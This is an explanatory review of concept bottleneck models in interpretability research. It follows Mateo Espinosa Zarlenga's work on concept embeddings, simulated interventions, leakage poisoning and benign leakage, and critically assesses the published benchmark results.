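# Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga's case for human-interpretable concept bottlenecks, and its limits

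## The argument for predicting through human concepts

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that first predicts a set of concepts, which are properties people can name and recognise in an input, and then predicts its answer from those concepts. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the design under that name in 2020. It is part of interpretability research, the branch of machine learning that aims to make the workings of models understandable to people.

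Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga grew up in Ecuador, studied at Cornell University, began a doctorate in computer science at Cambridge in 2021 and is now a junior research fellow at Oxford. In the Gates Cambridge scholarship profile *Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga*, the researcher traces an interest in interpretability to working at a machine-learning start-up and to a master's year, when it became clear that machine-learning systems often go unused because they are not interpretable, perhaps most of all in healthcare.

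### How a concept bottleneck works

The usual example is bird identification. CUB is a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with labels for visual attributes such as "black wings". In a CBM for this task, the concept encoder g takes a photograph x and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each concept, which approximates the probability that the bird has that property. The label predictor f takes these scores and returns a probability for each species, so the whole model is f(g(x)). In the simplest version, f is linear, so the total for each species is a weighted sum of the concept scores.

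Suppose the photograph shows a male scarlet tanager, a red bird with black wings. The male summer tanager is red all over. If glare on the feathers leads g to score "black wings" at 0.1, f will probably favour the summer tanager. A birdwatcher can overwrite the 0.1 with a 1, and f then recomputes the answer. This correction, called an intervention, requires no retraining, and its effect depends on f. In *Foundations of Interpretable Deep Learning*, a tutorial at the 2026 AAAI conference, Espinosa Zarlenga and Pietro Barbiero of IBM Research explain that correcting a concept helps when its weight is 10 but not when its weight is 0.1. In a plain CBM, correcting one concept also leaves the other concepts' scores unchanged, even when the properties usually go together.

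Training needs photographs that carry both a species label and concept labels. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, lists three ways of using them. In independent training, g learns to match the concept labels while f learns to get from the true concept labels to the species, and the halves meet only when the model is in use. Sequential training fixes g first and then trains f on the scores that g actually produces, mistakes included. Joint training adjusts both halves at once to minimise a weighted sum:

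(error of f(g(x)) on the species) + λ × (error of g(x) on the concepts)

λ sets the weight of concept accuracy relative to task accuracy. When λ is small, the species labels influence the concept scores more, and each score matches its named concept less closely.

The terms "incomplete" and "leakage" recur throughout this literature. A concept set is incomplete when it leaves out information needed to predict the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga's example is an animal classifier with no concept for scales, which will struggle to pick out reptiles however well it predicts everything else. Leakage is information in a concept's representation, or in a channel beside it, that the concept itself does not account for. For example, a bird either has black wings or it doesn't, but a score of 0.83 can carry more information than a yes or a no, and joint training can use it to encode hints about the species.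 A designer may also introduce leakage deliberately by giving f extra unnamed units that draw on the image. Most researchers in the field regard leakage as a defect, but Espinosa Zarlenga now defends some of it.

### The case for building one

The lectures begin with examples of harm. Barbiero and Espinosa Zarlenga cite press reports of a wrongful arrest that followed a facial-recognition match, an Amazon hiring tool that discriminated against women, and racist predictive-policing software. Jamnik, Shams and Espinosa Zarlenga (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a master's course at Cambridge, add networks for reading mammograms that relied mostly on healthy tissue instead of the tumour. They also include a disputed case, in which the news organisation ProPublica alleged that COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending for American courts, was racially biased. Later researchers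 argued that ProPublica's analysis was mistaken. This case may be the most instructive, because an opaque model makes both the accusation and the defence hard to check. However, none of these cases involved a concept bottleneck model. One trained on biased hiring records would presumably be biased too, and at best the bias would be easier to find.

European law gives another reason. The General Data Protection Regulation, as Barbiero and Espinosa Zarlenga quote it, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people affected by a high-risk system's decision the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from whoever deploys it. Neither passage mentions concepts, and a legal duty to explain would be an equally good reason to train an ordinary network and explain it afterwards. The argument therefore has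 to show that explaining it afterwards does not work well enough.

A common after-the-fact explanation is the saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most influenced an output. The fourth lecture in the University of Cambridge's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) series criticises such methods because their explanations may be wrong, which adds a second source of error to the model's own, and because different methods often disagree. It adds that they cannot capture causal relationships between input features, concepts and answers, and that people tend to find in an explanation what they already believed. In a 2018 experiment by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, which another session of the course summarises, some saliency methods produced similar maps even when the network's weights were random, and some did so when the training labels were random. A map that hardly changes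 when the network has learned nothing cannot reveal much about what a network has learned. But plain gradient maps and a method called GradCAM passed the basic checks, so the result counts against particular methods rather than the general approach.

The remedy in the University of Cambridge lecture is to "let the model explain itself". A CBM computes its answer from the concept scores, whereas a saliency map is a separate calculation about a finished model. If f is linear, anyone can read off how much "black wings" counts towards each species. This exposes only the second half of the computation. The encoder g is still an opaque network, and the scores don't show which pixels produced the black wings score. The lecture lists this among the open problems, along with the cost of concept labels, the difficulty of scaling to very large models, and the lack of well-defined concepts in domains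 such as speech and tabular data.

When a model predicts through named concepts, a person can intervene by changing the values of those concepts. The familiar use is to correct a mistake, which makes sense when the concept is easier to judge than the answer. Many people who could not name a tanager, for example, can see what colour its wings are. Espinosa Zarlenga thinks interventions are more useful than this suggests, because they also let an expert give the model a hint. A radiologist might tell it that an X-ray shows "bone spurs" before it processes the image. The radiologist has no practical way to put that knowledge into the pixels, but can express it as a concept the model uses. The expert may also know things that the image doesn't show, such as the patient's history, that help determine whether the concept is present.

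Interventions also test whether a model uses its concepts. A network might report accurate concept scores but predict the species by some other route, so that the scores don't affect the answer. To check, an experimenter sets concepts to their true values and measures task accuracy. If accuracy rises as more concepts are corrected, the model is using them, and if it stays flat, the model is not.

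This gives the field the last of its three standard measures:

- **Task accuracy** is how often the final answer is right.
- **Concept accuracy** is how well the predicted concepts match the labels.
- **Intervenability** is how far the answers improve as more concepts take their true values.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls all three proxies, since nobody has a measurable definition of interpretability that holds across tasks. An experimenter can compute them from a labelled dataset without asking anyone whether the model made sense. This matters for some larger claims, such as that concept bottlenecks promote trust. The abstract of *Concept Embedding Models*, a University of Cambridge talk on a later variant of the CBM, opens with the need for trustworthy systems and makes that claim. It lists results on accuracy, the meaning of the representations and the effect of interventions, but no measure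 of trust.

### Interpretability as matching inference

Espinosa Zarlenga and several co-authors have tried to supply the missing definition of interpretability. In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, a 2025 summer-school talk, Barbiero and Espinosa Zarlenga reviewed earlier attempts, including the idea that a method is interpretable if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results. They objected that these definitions are informal and give a designer nothing to build from. They also quoted a textbook's claim that no universal mathematical definition will ever exist.

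Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in the paper *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, turn the idea of predicting a model's results into an equation. Let m be the model, h the user's own reasoning, and τ a translation from the model's variables into the user's terms. The model is interpretable to that user if, for every input x,

τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)).

The user's translation of the model's output (left) must match the answer the user reaches unaided after translating the input (right).

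Their worked example is a model that takes two binary features of a written digit, X₁ and X₂, and returns a binary Y. At first nobody knows what the variables mean. In the proposed translation, X₁ means "is a one", X₂ means "is red" and Y means "is even". If the digits are all zeros and ones, the check runs as follows.

| X₁, X₂ | Model's output Y | Output, translated | Input, translated | User's own conclusion |
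|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 1 | even | not a one, red | even |
| 0, 0 | 1 | even | not a one, not red | even |
| 1, 0 | 0 | not even | a one, not red | not even |

The third and fifth columns agree in every row, so on these inputs the model is interpretable to anyone who knows that zero is even and one is odd. A bad translation breaks the agreement. If both values of X₁ were translated as "is a one", the user would call a zero odd, but the model's translated output would still be "even".

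Interpretability is therefore relative to a user, and it comes in degrees because the two routes may agree on some inputs and not on others. The table also shows how easily a partial check can mislead. It has no row for a red 1, so a model that called every red digit even would pass all three rows but fail on that missing fourth case.

Only a check of every possible input gives a guarantee, and the number of inputs explodes. A tiny image of 10 by 10 pixels, each black or white, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Here concepts enter the theory. If ten binary concepts contain everything in the image that bears on the answer, the user needs to check only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and each check covers all the images that share those concept values. The formal condition is

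I(Y; X | C) = 0,

where I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The equation states that once the concepts C are known, the input X reveals nothing further about the answer Y, so the user can ignore the pixels.

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) develop this into four requirements in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*. They call the requirements symmetries, a word physicists and geometers use for structure that a transformation leaves unchanged.

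- *Inference equivariance* is the matching in the table: a user can correctly predict the model's outputs.
- *Information invariance* means that the model compresses its input without losing anything relevant to the answer, which is the condition above.
- *Concept-closure invariance* means that a concept picks out the same objects for the model as for the user, so that "red" may become the Latin "rubrum" but not "unum".
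- *Structural invariance* means that the model belongs to a family of functions the user can reason about, so that someone who can reason only in linear terms gets a linear model.

The paper's hypothesis is that these four requirements suffice. Under this hypothesis, saliency maps and related methods fall short. They work in the original space of pixels and don't guarantee a smaller set of variables that contains what matters, so the impossible check remains as large as it was. A CBM addresses each requirement through a narrow middle stage, concept labels that tie the scores to human meanings, and usually a linear f.

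The counting argument carries over only partly to a real task. CUB models commonly use 112 binary concepts. If these are treated as independent, they have 2¹¹² combinations, about 5.2 × 10³³, which is 4,096 times as many as the toy image has states. Concepts still shrink the problem, because real photographs have vastly more than 100 pixels and real birds show only a small share of the possible combinations, but too many combinations remain to check one by one. Barbiero and Espinosa Zarlenga meet the same problem in their tutorial when they consider writing out a truth table from concepts to answers. One way around it is to make the model select a few concepts for each answer and then derive a short logical rule from those. A linear f on CUB has 112 × 200 = 22,400 weights, which a person could read, though it would be laborious. That readability depends at least as much on the simple form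 of f as on the concepts.

The saving applies to the step from concepts to answer, and it assumes that the model's concept of "black wings" matches the user's. Proving this for every possible photograph would bring back the enormous check on pixels. In practice, researchers train g against human labels and measure concept accuracy on a sample, which provides good evidence but falls well short of the guarantee the theory was meant to provide.

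Intervenability is also looser than the definition it stands in for. The tutorial treats it as a test of whether the model, given an expert's concepts, returns the answer the expert would. Experimenters instead plot average accuracy, scored against the dataset's labels. That accuracy can rise even if the model combines the concepts in a way no ornithologist would recognise.

The theory's condition I(Y; X | C) = 0 is in tension with Espinosa Zarlenga's other work. It holds for a model's own output whenever the label predictor receives only yes-or-no concepts, but it holds for the true species only if the concept set is complete. Espinosa Zarlenga thinks concept sets are normally incomplete in real data, because concept labels are expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept that a future task will need. The designer must then accept a less accurate model or let other information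 influence the prediction. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026), a successor theory that replaces the four symmetries with three, starts from strict premises. Each concept must have the same meaning for model and user, the model may combine concepts only in ways the user can follow, and "fixing the concepts should fix the model output", so that changing the background behind an apple cannot change the prediction. Barbiero and colleagues add that a model can meet such requirements without losing accuracy, and they attribute the supposed trade-off to poor design. Espinosa Zarlenga co-authored that paper and, in the same month, June 2026, published the single-author case for letting some of the other information through.

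## Benchmark experiments with simulated corrections

Espinosa Zarlenga's first design for letting extra information reach the answer was the concept embedding model (CEM), introduced in 2022 by a team led from the University of Cambridge, with Espinosa Zarlenga and Barbiero as joint first authors. The team wanted a CBM that would stay accurate with an incomplete concept set and still respond to interventions. A 2023 model addressed a weakness in how CEMs learn to use corrections, and a 2025 model addressed a failure on unfamiliar images. In all three papers, a program simulates the person who intervenes. It reads the true concept values from the dataset's labels and gives them to the model.

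### Two vectors for each concept

A plain CBM gives the label predictor f one number per concept, so this section calls it a scalar CBM. For each concept, a CEM instead computes two vectors (lists of numbers) from the photograph. One, c⁺, represents the concept as true, and the other, c⁻, represents it as false. A scoring function takes both and returns p, the probability that the concept is present. The label predictor then receives the mixture

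p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻.

In an invented example with vectors of two numbers, the model computes p = 0.1, c⁺ = (2, 0) and c⁻ = (0, 1) for "black wings", so the mixture is (0.2, 0.9). A birdwatcher who can see that the wings are black sets p to 1, and the mixture becomes (2, 0). If f multiplies the mixture's two numbers by 3 and −1 when it scores the scarlet tanager, the concept's contribution to that species' score rises from −0.3 to 6.

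Both vectors depend on the photograph, so they can carry details that none of the concepts describe. This lets a CEM compensate for an incomplete concept set, but it makes f harder to interpret. In a scalar CBM with a linear f, "black wings" has one fixed weight for each species. In a CEM, another photograph of a black-winged bird might produce c⁺ = (1, 1), and the same concept would then contribute 2 instead of 6. The vectors for CUB had 16 entries each, so f received 1,792 unnamed numbers instead of 112 concept scores.

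The team also changed the training so that, for each concept in each example, p has a 25% chance of being replaced by the true label. When this happens, f receives only the correct vector, and the species error adjusts only that vector. These random interventions made CEMs respond much better to later corrections. The benefit levelled off at around 25%, and higher probabilities slightly reduced accuracy when no corrections were made.

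### The 2022 results

The experiments covered five tasks, three of them small and synthetic, with five training runs for each model. CUB was the task with a complete concept set. The team built an incomplete task from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. They took eight yes-or-no attributes and made each of the 256 possible combinations a class. They gave the models only six of the attributes as concepts, so getting all six right still leaves four possible classes.

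The comparison included a hybrid CBM, in which extra unnamed units also feed f. It had the same total number of units as the CEM. The table shows average task accuracy, in per cent, before any interventions.

| Task | Scalar CBM | Hybrid CBM | CEM | Network without concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 51.42 | 99.23 | 99.17 | 99.33 |
| Trigonometry | 98.37 | 98.67 | 98.43 | 98.47 |
| Dot | 48.17 | 96.67 | 97.13 | 97.57 |
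| CUB | 72.98 | 70.70 | 77.11 | 73.41 |
| CelebA | 25.07 | 30.24 | 30.63 | 26.80 |

According to the paper's text, the CEM scores up to 45 points higher than scalar CBMs on Dot and 5 points higher than the network without concepts on CelebA. In the paper's table, these leads are about 49 and 4 points.

The Dot result is less impressive than it looks. The team designed the task to show the advantage of vectors over single numbers. It draws two random arrows, and each concept records which side of a fixed line one arrow falls on. The answer is whether the arrows point within 90 degrees of each other. This is true for 75% of pairs on the same side and 25% of pairs on opposite sides, so a model that made the best use of the two concepts would score 75%. The scalar CBM did no better than chance because its f was linear, and no weighted sum of the two concepts can express "same side".

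XOR is a clearer example. Its label is yes when exactly one of two concepts is true, so the concepts fully determine the label, yet the scalar CBM still scored 51%. A second layer in the label predictor f could have solved the task, so the gap on these synthetic tasks comes partly from f's simplicity and not only from representing each concept as a single number.

On CelebA the hybrid CBM was almost as accurate as the CEM, so only the CEM's response to interventions could justify its more elaborate design. Interventions barely changed the hybrid's accuracy, presumably because f could rely on the unnamed units. The CEM's accuracy rose as the program set more concepts to their true values, and on CelebA it ended up far more accurate than the scalar CBMs. On CUB, where the concepts are complete, most scalar CBMs gained more from correct interventions than the CEM did.

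The team also tested wrong interventions. Scalar CBMs lost accuracy quickly, while the CEM tolerated a few mistakes before its accuracy fell. They suggest that even the wrong vector still carries information useful for the task. That would limit the harm from a user's mistakes, but it also weakens the user's control, because setting "black wings" to false does not remove everything the vectors hold about the bird.

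The paper concludes that the CEM is the first concept-based model that "does not need to compromise between task accuracy, concept interpretability or intervention power". Interpretability here is measured by a new concept alignment score, which reflects whether photographs grouped by similar representations share the same true label for each concept. On CUB the CEM scored 86.14 and the scalar CBM 80.79. But the network without concepts scored 82.12, even though it was trained without concept labels. According to the team, many CUB concepts occur only in particular species, so a network that sorts birds by species also sorts them by concept. Because the score ranks an opaque network above a CBM, it is weak support for the paper's claim about interpretability.

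In another experiment, the team trained CEMs on only 28 of the CUB concepts, then used a simple linear model to predict the other 84 from the vectors. Its predictions were correct 94.33% of the time, against 91.83% for the hybrid CBM. The team treats this as evidence that the CEM's representations are more interpretable. It is also evidence of leakage, since vectors named after 28 concepts held information about 84 others.

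### Training for corrections

Training with random interventions treats every concept as equally likely to be corrected, and penalises a wrong answer equally however many concepts the model has received. Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Receive Help*, tried to fix both problems with the intervention-aware concept embedding model (IntCEM).

An IntCEM has an additional component, a policy, that selects the next concept for a person to supply. Its input is the current set of concept vectors and a record of which concepts the person has already set. During training, the policy learns to imitate an oracle that has access to the correct class. The oracle tries each remaining concept and picks the one whose true value would most increase the probability of that class. The oracle isn't available once the model is in use, so the policy has to choose from its inputs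 alone.

Each training step simulates a short consultation:

1. The procedure sets a random selection of concepts to their true values, each with probability 0.25.
2. It draws a number T of further interventions. The maximum rises from 2 to 6 as training proceeds.
3. The policy picks T more concepts, one at a time, and the procedure fills in their true values.
4. The procedure compares the model's answer with the correct one before and after these T interventions.

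If E₀ is the error before them and E_T the error after them, the penalty on the answer is

(E₀ + γᵀE_T) / (1 + γᵀ).

The experiments generally used γ = 1.1. An error after one intervention therefore counts 1.1 times as much as an error before any, and an error after six counts about 1.77 times as much. Mistakes count more when the model has had more information.

The tests used CUB, CelebA and a task of adding handwritten digits, along with incomplete versions of CUB and the digit task. Without interventions, the best IntCEM scored 78.03% on CUB, slightly below the CEM's 79.00%. On CelebA it scored 38.09%, compared with the CEM's 31.04%, but that gain needed a heavy weight on imitating the oracle. On CUB, the same setting lowered task accuracy to 76.20% and the concept score to 89.63, compared with the CEM's 94.46, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. At least on CUB, the designer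 has to choose between quick gains from a few interventions and more accurate concept predictions.

With interventions, the IntCEM outperformed the other models on all five tasks. On CUB and CelebA, random interventions on about a quarter of the concepts improved accuracy by roughly 10%. After many interventions, an IntCEM that received concepts in random order overtook a CEM that received them in the oracle's order. This suggests that most of the improvement comes from how the model uses the concepts it receives. The policy still contributed, because an otherwise similar model trained with random choices did worse. When the model was in use, the policy chose concepts at least as well as CooP, an earlier selection method, and did so up to about twice as fast.

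These tests also gave better evidence for the 2022 design than Dot had, because its vectors still helped substantially when the missing information came from real photographs. When the models received only a quarter of CUB's concept groups, the CEM scored 75.52% without interventions, compared with 59.73% for the standard scalar CBM. Another scalar version, whose concept scores could go below 0 or above 1, averaged 68.42%, but its results varied widely between runs.

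Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found more leakage in IntCEMs than in CBMs or CEMs. They suggested that leakage might be "a healthy byproduct" of richer representations. This was an early form of the position that Espinosa Zarlenga defended in 2026. They also warned that training a model to respond strongly to interventions makes it respond strongly to malicious ones too.

### When extra information spoils a correction

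The 2022 and 2023 experiments used test images much like the training images. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) asked how interventions work on images that differ from the training images, such as a noisy X-ray that a radiologist can still read. An expert's corrections ought to be most valuable on such images, because the model is more likely to make errors on them.

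They found that CEMs benefited much less from corrections on such images. In the invented tanager example, if noise in the photograph changes c⁺ from (2, 0) to (−1, 3), then f receives (−1, 3) when the birdwatcher correctly sets p to 1. With the same weights of 3 and −1, the contribution to the scarlet tanager falls from −1.5 to −6, so a correct intervention has made the right answer less likely. In this problem, which the researchers call leakage poisoning, information from the image stays in the vectors after the intervention and can mislead f when the image is unfamiliar.

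Once a person has set every concept, a scalar CBM is equally accurate on clean and noisy photographs, because the label predictor f receives the same ones and zeros for both. In a CEM, a gap in accuracy remains even when every concept is correct.

The remedy, MixCEM, splits each vector into a shared part a, which is the same for every image, and a residual r, which depends on the image. For the "true" vector,

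c⁺ = a⁺ + (1 − H(p))·r⁺,

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of the concept prediction, a measure of its uncertainty. The "false" vector has the same form. At p = 0.5, H is 1 and the residual disappears. At p = 0.9 about 53% of it remains, and at p = 0.99 about 92%. The authors chose this rule because concept predictions on noisy images were noticeably less certain. It has an obvious gap, since a confident prediction on a strange image lets most of the residual through. A calibration step after training reduces overconfidence.

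The training also penalises errors that the model makes when it uses only the shared vectors selected by the true concepts, without the residuals. This pushes information about the answer into the shared vectors, which noise cannot affect. As a further safeguard, the procedure drops residuals at random during training.

The main experiments used six image tasks, including CUB, CelebA and AwA2, a dataset of 50 kinds of animal with 85 concepts. Each model was trained three times. Test images were made unfamiliar by changing as many as 10% of the colour values in each to their minimum or maximum. On a version of AwA2 with only nine concepts, MixCEM's accuracy on these noisy images after interventions was up to about 48 points higher than the CEM's and 41 points higher than the IntCEM's. With all concepts set, it also led both by up to about 20 points on images shrunk to a quarter of their size.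 MixCEM was also ahead when the models were trained on handwritten digits and tested on photographed house numbers.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also propose that, after an intervention, a model should be at least as accurate as an ideal classifier that sees only the concepts the person supplied. If it is less accurate, the information it takes from the image is making its predictions worse. Among the models built to cope with incomplete sets of concepts, only MixCEM usually met this standard on noisy images. It failed on CIFAR-10, a set of small object photographs, and briefly on CelebA. The researchers attribute both failures to unreliable concept labels.

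These gains depend heavily on the interventions. On CUB with a quarter of its concept groups, MixCEM scored 74.54% on clean images. With 5% noise and no interventions, it scored 29.69%, while the CEM scored 24.08%. In another test, each species appeared against a typical background in training, and the backgrounds were then changed. When the concepts were complete, scalar CBMs did better than MixCEM on the new backgrounds before any interventions.

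Given the 2025 results, the 2022 claim that a CEM involves no compromise can hold only for images like those in the training data, because on other images the same image-dependent vectors that make up for missing concepts undermine interventions. The 2025 paper describes a trade-off between avoiding leakage poisoning and achieving high accuracy. MixCEM reduces this trade-off with a small loss of accuracy on clean images, where it was at most about two points below the best concept-based model. On noisy images with incomplete concepts, interventions did not always restore its accuracy to the level it reached on clean images.

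### What a simulated correction measures

Giving every model the same true concept values is a fair way to compare designs, and it can rule out a design. If perfect corrections do not improve a hybrid CBM's predictions, a human expert's imperfect ones will not either.

A good response to simulated corrections is harder to interpret. The program sets concepts to their true values whether or not the model had them wrong, so the experiment doesn't test whether a real user would notice a mistake, which may be the hardest part. A good response also doesn't show that the model's own concept predictions are accurate. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues removed the penalty for wrong concept predictions on a reduced version of CUB, MixCEM's concept predictions got worse, but it still improved greatly with interventions. The 2022 paper nevertheless uses accuracy after interventions as its measure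 of user trust.

The labels also make the simulated expert unrealistically helpful. In the standard version of CUB, every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, which come from a majority vote across that species. The female scarlet tanager is yellowish, but her photograph has the same colour labels as the red male's. A birdwatcher who entered the colours in the picture would contradict the dataset, while the simulated expert enters the species' typical colours, which reveal part of the answer. AwA2 labels its animals in the same way. On CelebA, the labels reveal the class even more directly, because the attributes define the class and each one supplied rules out half the possible classes.

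In the noise tests, the program has another advantage over a radiologist. It can supply the correct concept however degraded the image is, whereas a radiologist can correct only what is still visible. The 2025 paper acknowledges that MixCEM may not block leakage poisoning when an expert cannot make out the concept. The 2022 tests included wrong interventions, but these were made on randomly chosen concepts. People probably make most of their mistakes on features that are small, hidden or ambiguous, where the model is also likely to be wrong. The 2023 paper left large user studies to future work.

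## Proofs and tests on information outside the named concepts

Koh and colleagues introduced the CBM in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) and wrote that its prediction relies on the input "entirely through the bottleneck". This is true by construction, but the score for "black wings" can still carry information about much more than wings. In the resulting debate, Espinosa Zarlenga has co-authored a critique of concept encoders, written the June 2026 defence of leakage, and co-authored an October 2026 paper that proves a limit to that defence.

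### What a concept score can carry

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues trained models to grade osteoarthritis from X-rays using only one of ten clinical concepts at a time. A predictor given the true value of the tenth concept had a root-mean-square error of 0.80. A jointly trained CBM with the same single concept had an error of 0.44, nearly as low as the 0.42 it reached with all ten. The CBM's value for that concept must therefore have carried information about the grade that the concept itself does not contain. Sequential and independent training gave errors of 0.75 and 0.79, much closer to 0.80, and the researchers suggested that independent training might be the only sound method.

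Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found leakage under sequential training too. They used "is a four" and "is a five" as the concepts for a set of handwritten digits that contained no fours or fives. Both concepts are false for every digit in the set, so a classifier that used their true values to tell odd digits from even ones would be right 50% of the time. A classifier that used the encoder's scores was right 69% of the time. The score for "is a four" depends on how far an image lies from the encoder's boundary between fours and other digits, so it varies even among digits that are clearly not fours, and the classifier can use those differences.

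Mahinpei and colleagues also tried adding an unnamed unit to hold whatever the concepts leave out. The answer in this test depended on three independent yes-or-no properties, and the model had labels for two. The extra unit did not reliably capture the third property, and it sometimes carried information about the two labelled ones.

A concept score can also be correct without depending on the part of the image that the concept describes. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024), Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues blacked out parts of CUB photographs. Hiding the body part that a concept describes changed the concept's score by 0.113 on average, while hiding an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. The model could still predict a bird's tail colour with the tail covered, because it inferred the colour from the head and body. CUB's labels encourage this shortcut by assigning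 the same concepts to every bird of a species.

But the problem also appeared in synthetic images, where the researchers had chosen each shape independently of the others, so no such shortcut existed. They could completely reverse a seven-layer encoder's score for a shape by altering pixels away from it. CEMs were no better at using the right part of a CUB photograph, and their scores changed by 0.035 and 0.034. Raman and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from leakage because it concerns which part of the image the encoder uses, while leakage concerns what the score reveals about the answer. A user who assumes that the score for "black tail" is based on the tail will be misled.

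Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective, which encourages a representation to contain everything about its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing more. At the extreme, the representation of "black wings" could encode the whole photograph and still predict the concept perfectly. They propose adding a penalty that, for a yes-or-no concept, grows with the squared distance between the representation and a fixed target, which is 3 when the concept is true and −3 when it is false. A representation that always equalled its target could carry no information except whether the concept is true.

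The table compares an ordinary CBM with one under the strongest penalty. Leakage here is the percentage of uncertainty about omitted attributes that the representations remove, beyond what the concepts already reveal. MPI3D and Shapes3D show simple objects, and the task is to name the shape.

| Dataset | Leakage, CBM | Leakage, with penalty | Task accuracy, CBM | Task accuracy, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
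| MPI3D | 28.1 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 |
| Shapes3D | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| CUB | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 |
| AwA2 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 88.7 |

Concept accuracy fell only slightly on CUB, from 96.3% to 95.8%. On the simple images, the penalty removed all the measured leakage but also most of the task accuracy, because the named concepts contain little information about shape. Almudévar and colleagues argue that such a loss "should not be viewed negatively", since it shows that the predictions rely less on outside information. That is fair as a diagnosis, but nobody would use a model that gets the shape right only a quarter of the time. On CIFAR-10, the penalty barely reduced the leakage. For future work, Almudévar and colleagues propose a separate variable for the task information that the concepts miss, which is close to the design Espinosa Zarlenga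 defends.

### Measuring leakage

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) distinguishes leakage about the task from leakage about other concepts. Both have a formal definition. Let Cᵢ be the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ the model's representation of it, and Y the answer. There is leakage about the task when

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y),

so that the representation reveals more about the answer than the true concept does. There is leakage about another concept when

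I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ), with j ≠ i.

Some overlap between concepts is legitimate. If black wings and red bodies often go together, the true label for one gives some information about the other. Leakage occurs only when the representation gives more information than the true label does. The digit experiment is a clear case of leakage about the task. Its true labels never vary, so they can't help predict whether a digit is odd, but the scores still contain information about whether it is.

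These inequalities compare only amounts of information, regardless of what it is about. A bad score for "black wings" could lack some of the information it should carry about the species, include an equal amount from the shape of the beak, and still pass the test. This weakness also affects the October 2026 proof.

### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage occurs and can do harm. The June 2026 defence starts from incomplete concept sets, which omit information in the input that helps predict the label (I(Y; X | C) > 0). A label predictor that receives only pure concepts cannot use this information, so it must be less accurate than a model that can. This step is hard to fault, and the results of Almudévar and colleagues illustrate it. The defence also depends on users being unwilling to accept the lower accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga cites user studies in which people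 put accuracy ahead of interpretability, though an auditor might reasonably prefer interpretability.

The proposal is to allow leakage but control where it goes. Suppose each concept's representation divides into a part C̄ᵢ, which an intervention changes, and a residual Rᵢ, which it leaves alone. Leakage is benign if two conditions hold:

- *Sufficiency*: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The residuals together, written R, contain whatever the image reveals about the answer beyond the concepts.
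- *Localisation*: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ), where −i means all the concepts except i. The adjustable part adds as much about the answer to the rest of the bottleneck as the true concept adds to the other true concepts.

To encourage sufficiency, Espinosa Zarlenga adds the full-intervention loss to training. This penalty equals the model's error on the task when all its concepts are set to their true values. The proof that it works is short. If f is flexible enough, the lowest error it can reach is the uncertainty about the answer that remains given the concepts and the residuals:

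H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C).

H(Y | C) depends only on the data, so training can lower the error only by raising I(Y; R | C). This term is at most I(Y; X | C), and sufficiency holds when it reaches that limit.

The proof assumes that interventions act on the concept part alone, so it does not establish localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that localisation arises because neural networks favour simple solutions, and it is simpler for f to read a concept from the place where interventions write it than from a second copy elsewhere. In an experiment that supports this, an ordinary network received no penalty for wrong concept predictions, but computing the full-intervention loss involved overwriting 22 of its internal units with true concept values during training. Afterwards, the units' own values tracked those concepts with an average ROC-AUC of 80.79%. ROC-AUC is the chance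 that a photograph with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing would give 50%.

Benign leakage is a property of the representations, and the label predictor f may still ignore the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore calls it necessary but not sufficient for a model to be both accurate and responsive to interventions. It also matters where the leaked information is stored. On AwA2 with nine concepts, jointly trained scalar CBMs with the new penalty started out more accurate than independently trained ones, then lost accuracy as interventions overwrote the scores that held the extra information.

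### Twenty-two concepts and 500 unnamed units

In the main test, the models had only 22 of CUB's 112 concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga compared an independently trained scalar CBM, which has very little leakage, with a hybrid CBM that had 500 unnamed units and used the full-intervention loss. Before interventions, the hybrid scored 73.31% on the task and the independent model scored 47.61%. Their concept predictions were about equally good, with ROC-AUCs of 93.65% and 93.90%. The hybrid also responded well to interventions, unlike large hybrids trained without that loss.

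This answers the claim that leakage necessarily ruins interventions. Espinosa Zarlenga also uses the test to answer the claim that leakage makes a model less interpretable, but the evidence there is weaker. Concept ROC-AUC measures how well a score predicts its concept, but, as Almudévar and colleagues point out, a score can predict its concept perfectly and still contain much other information.

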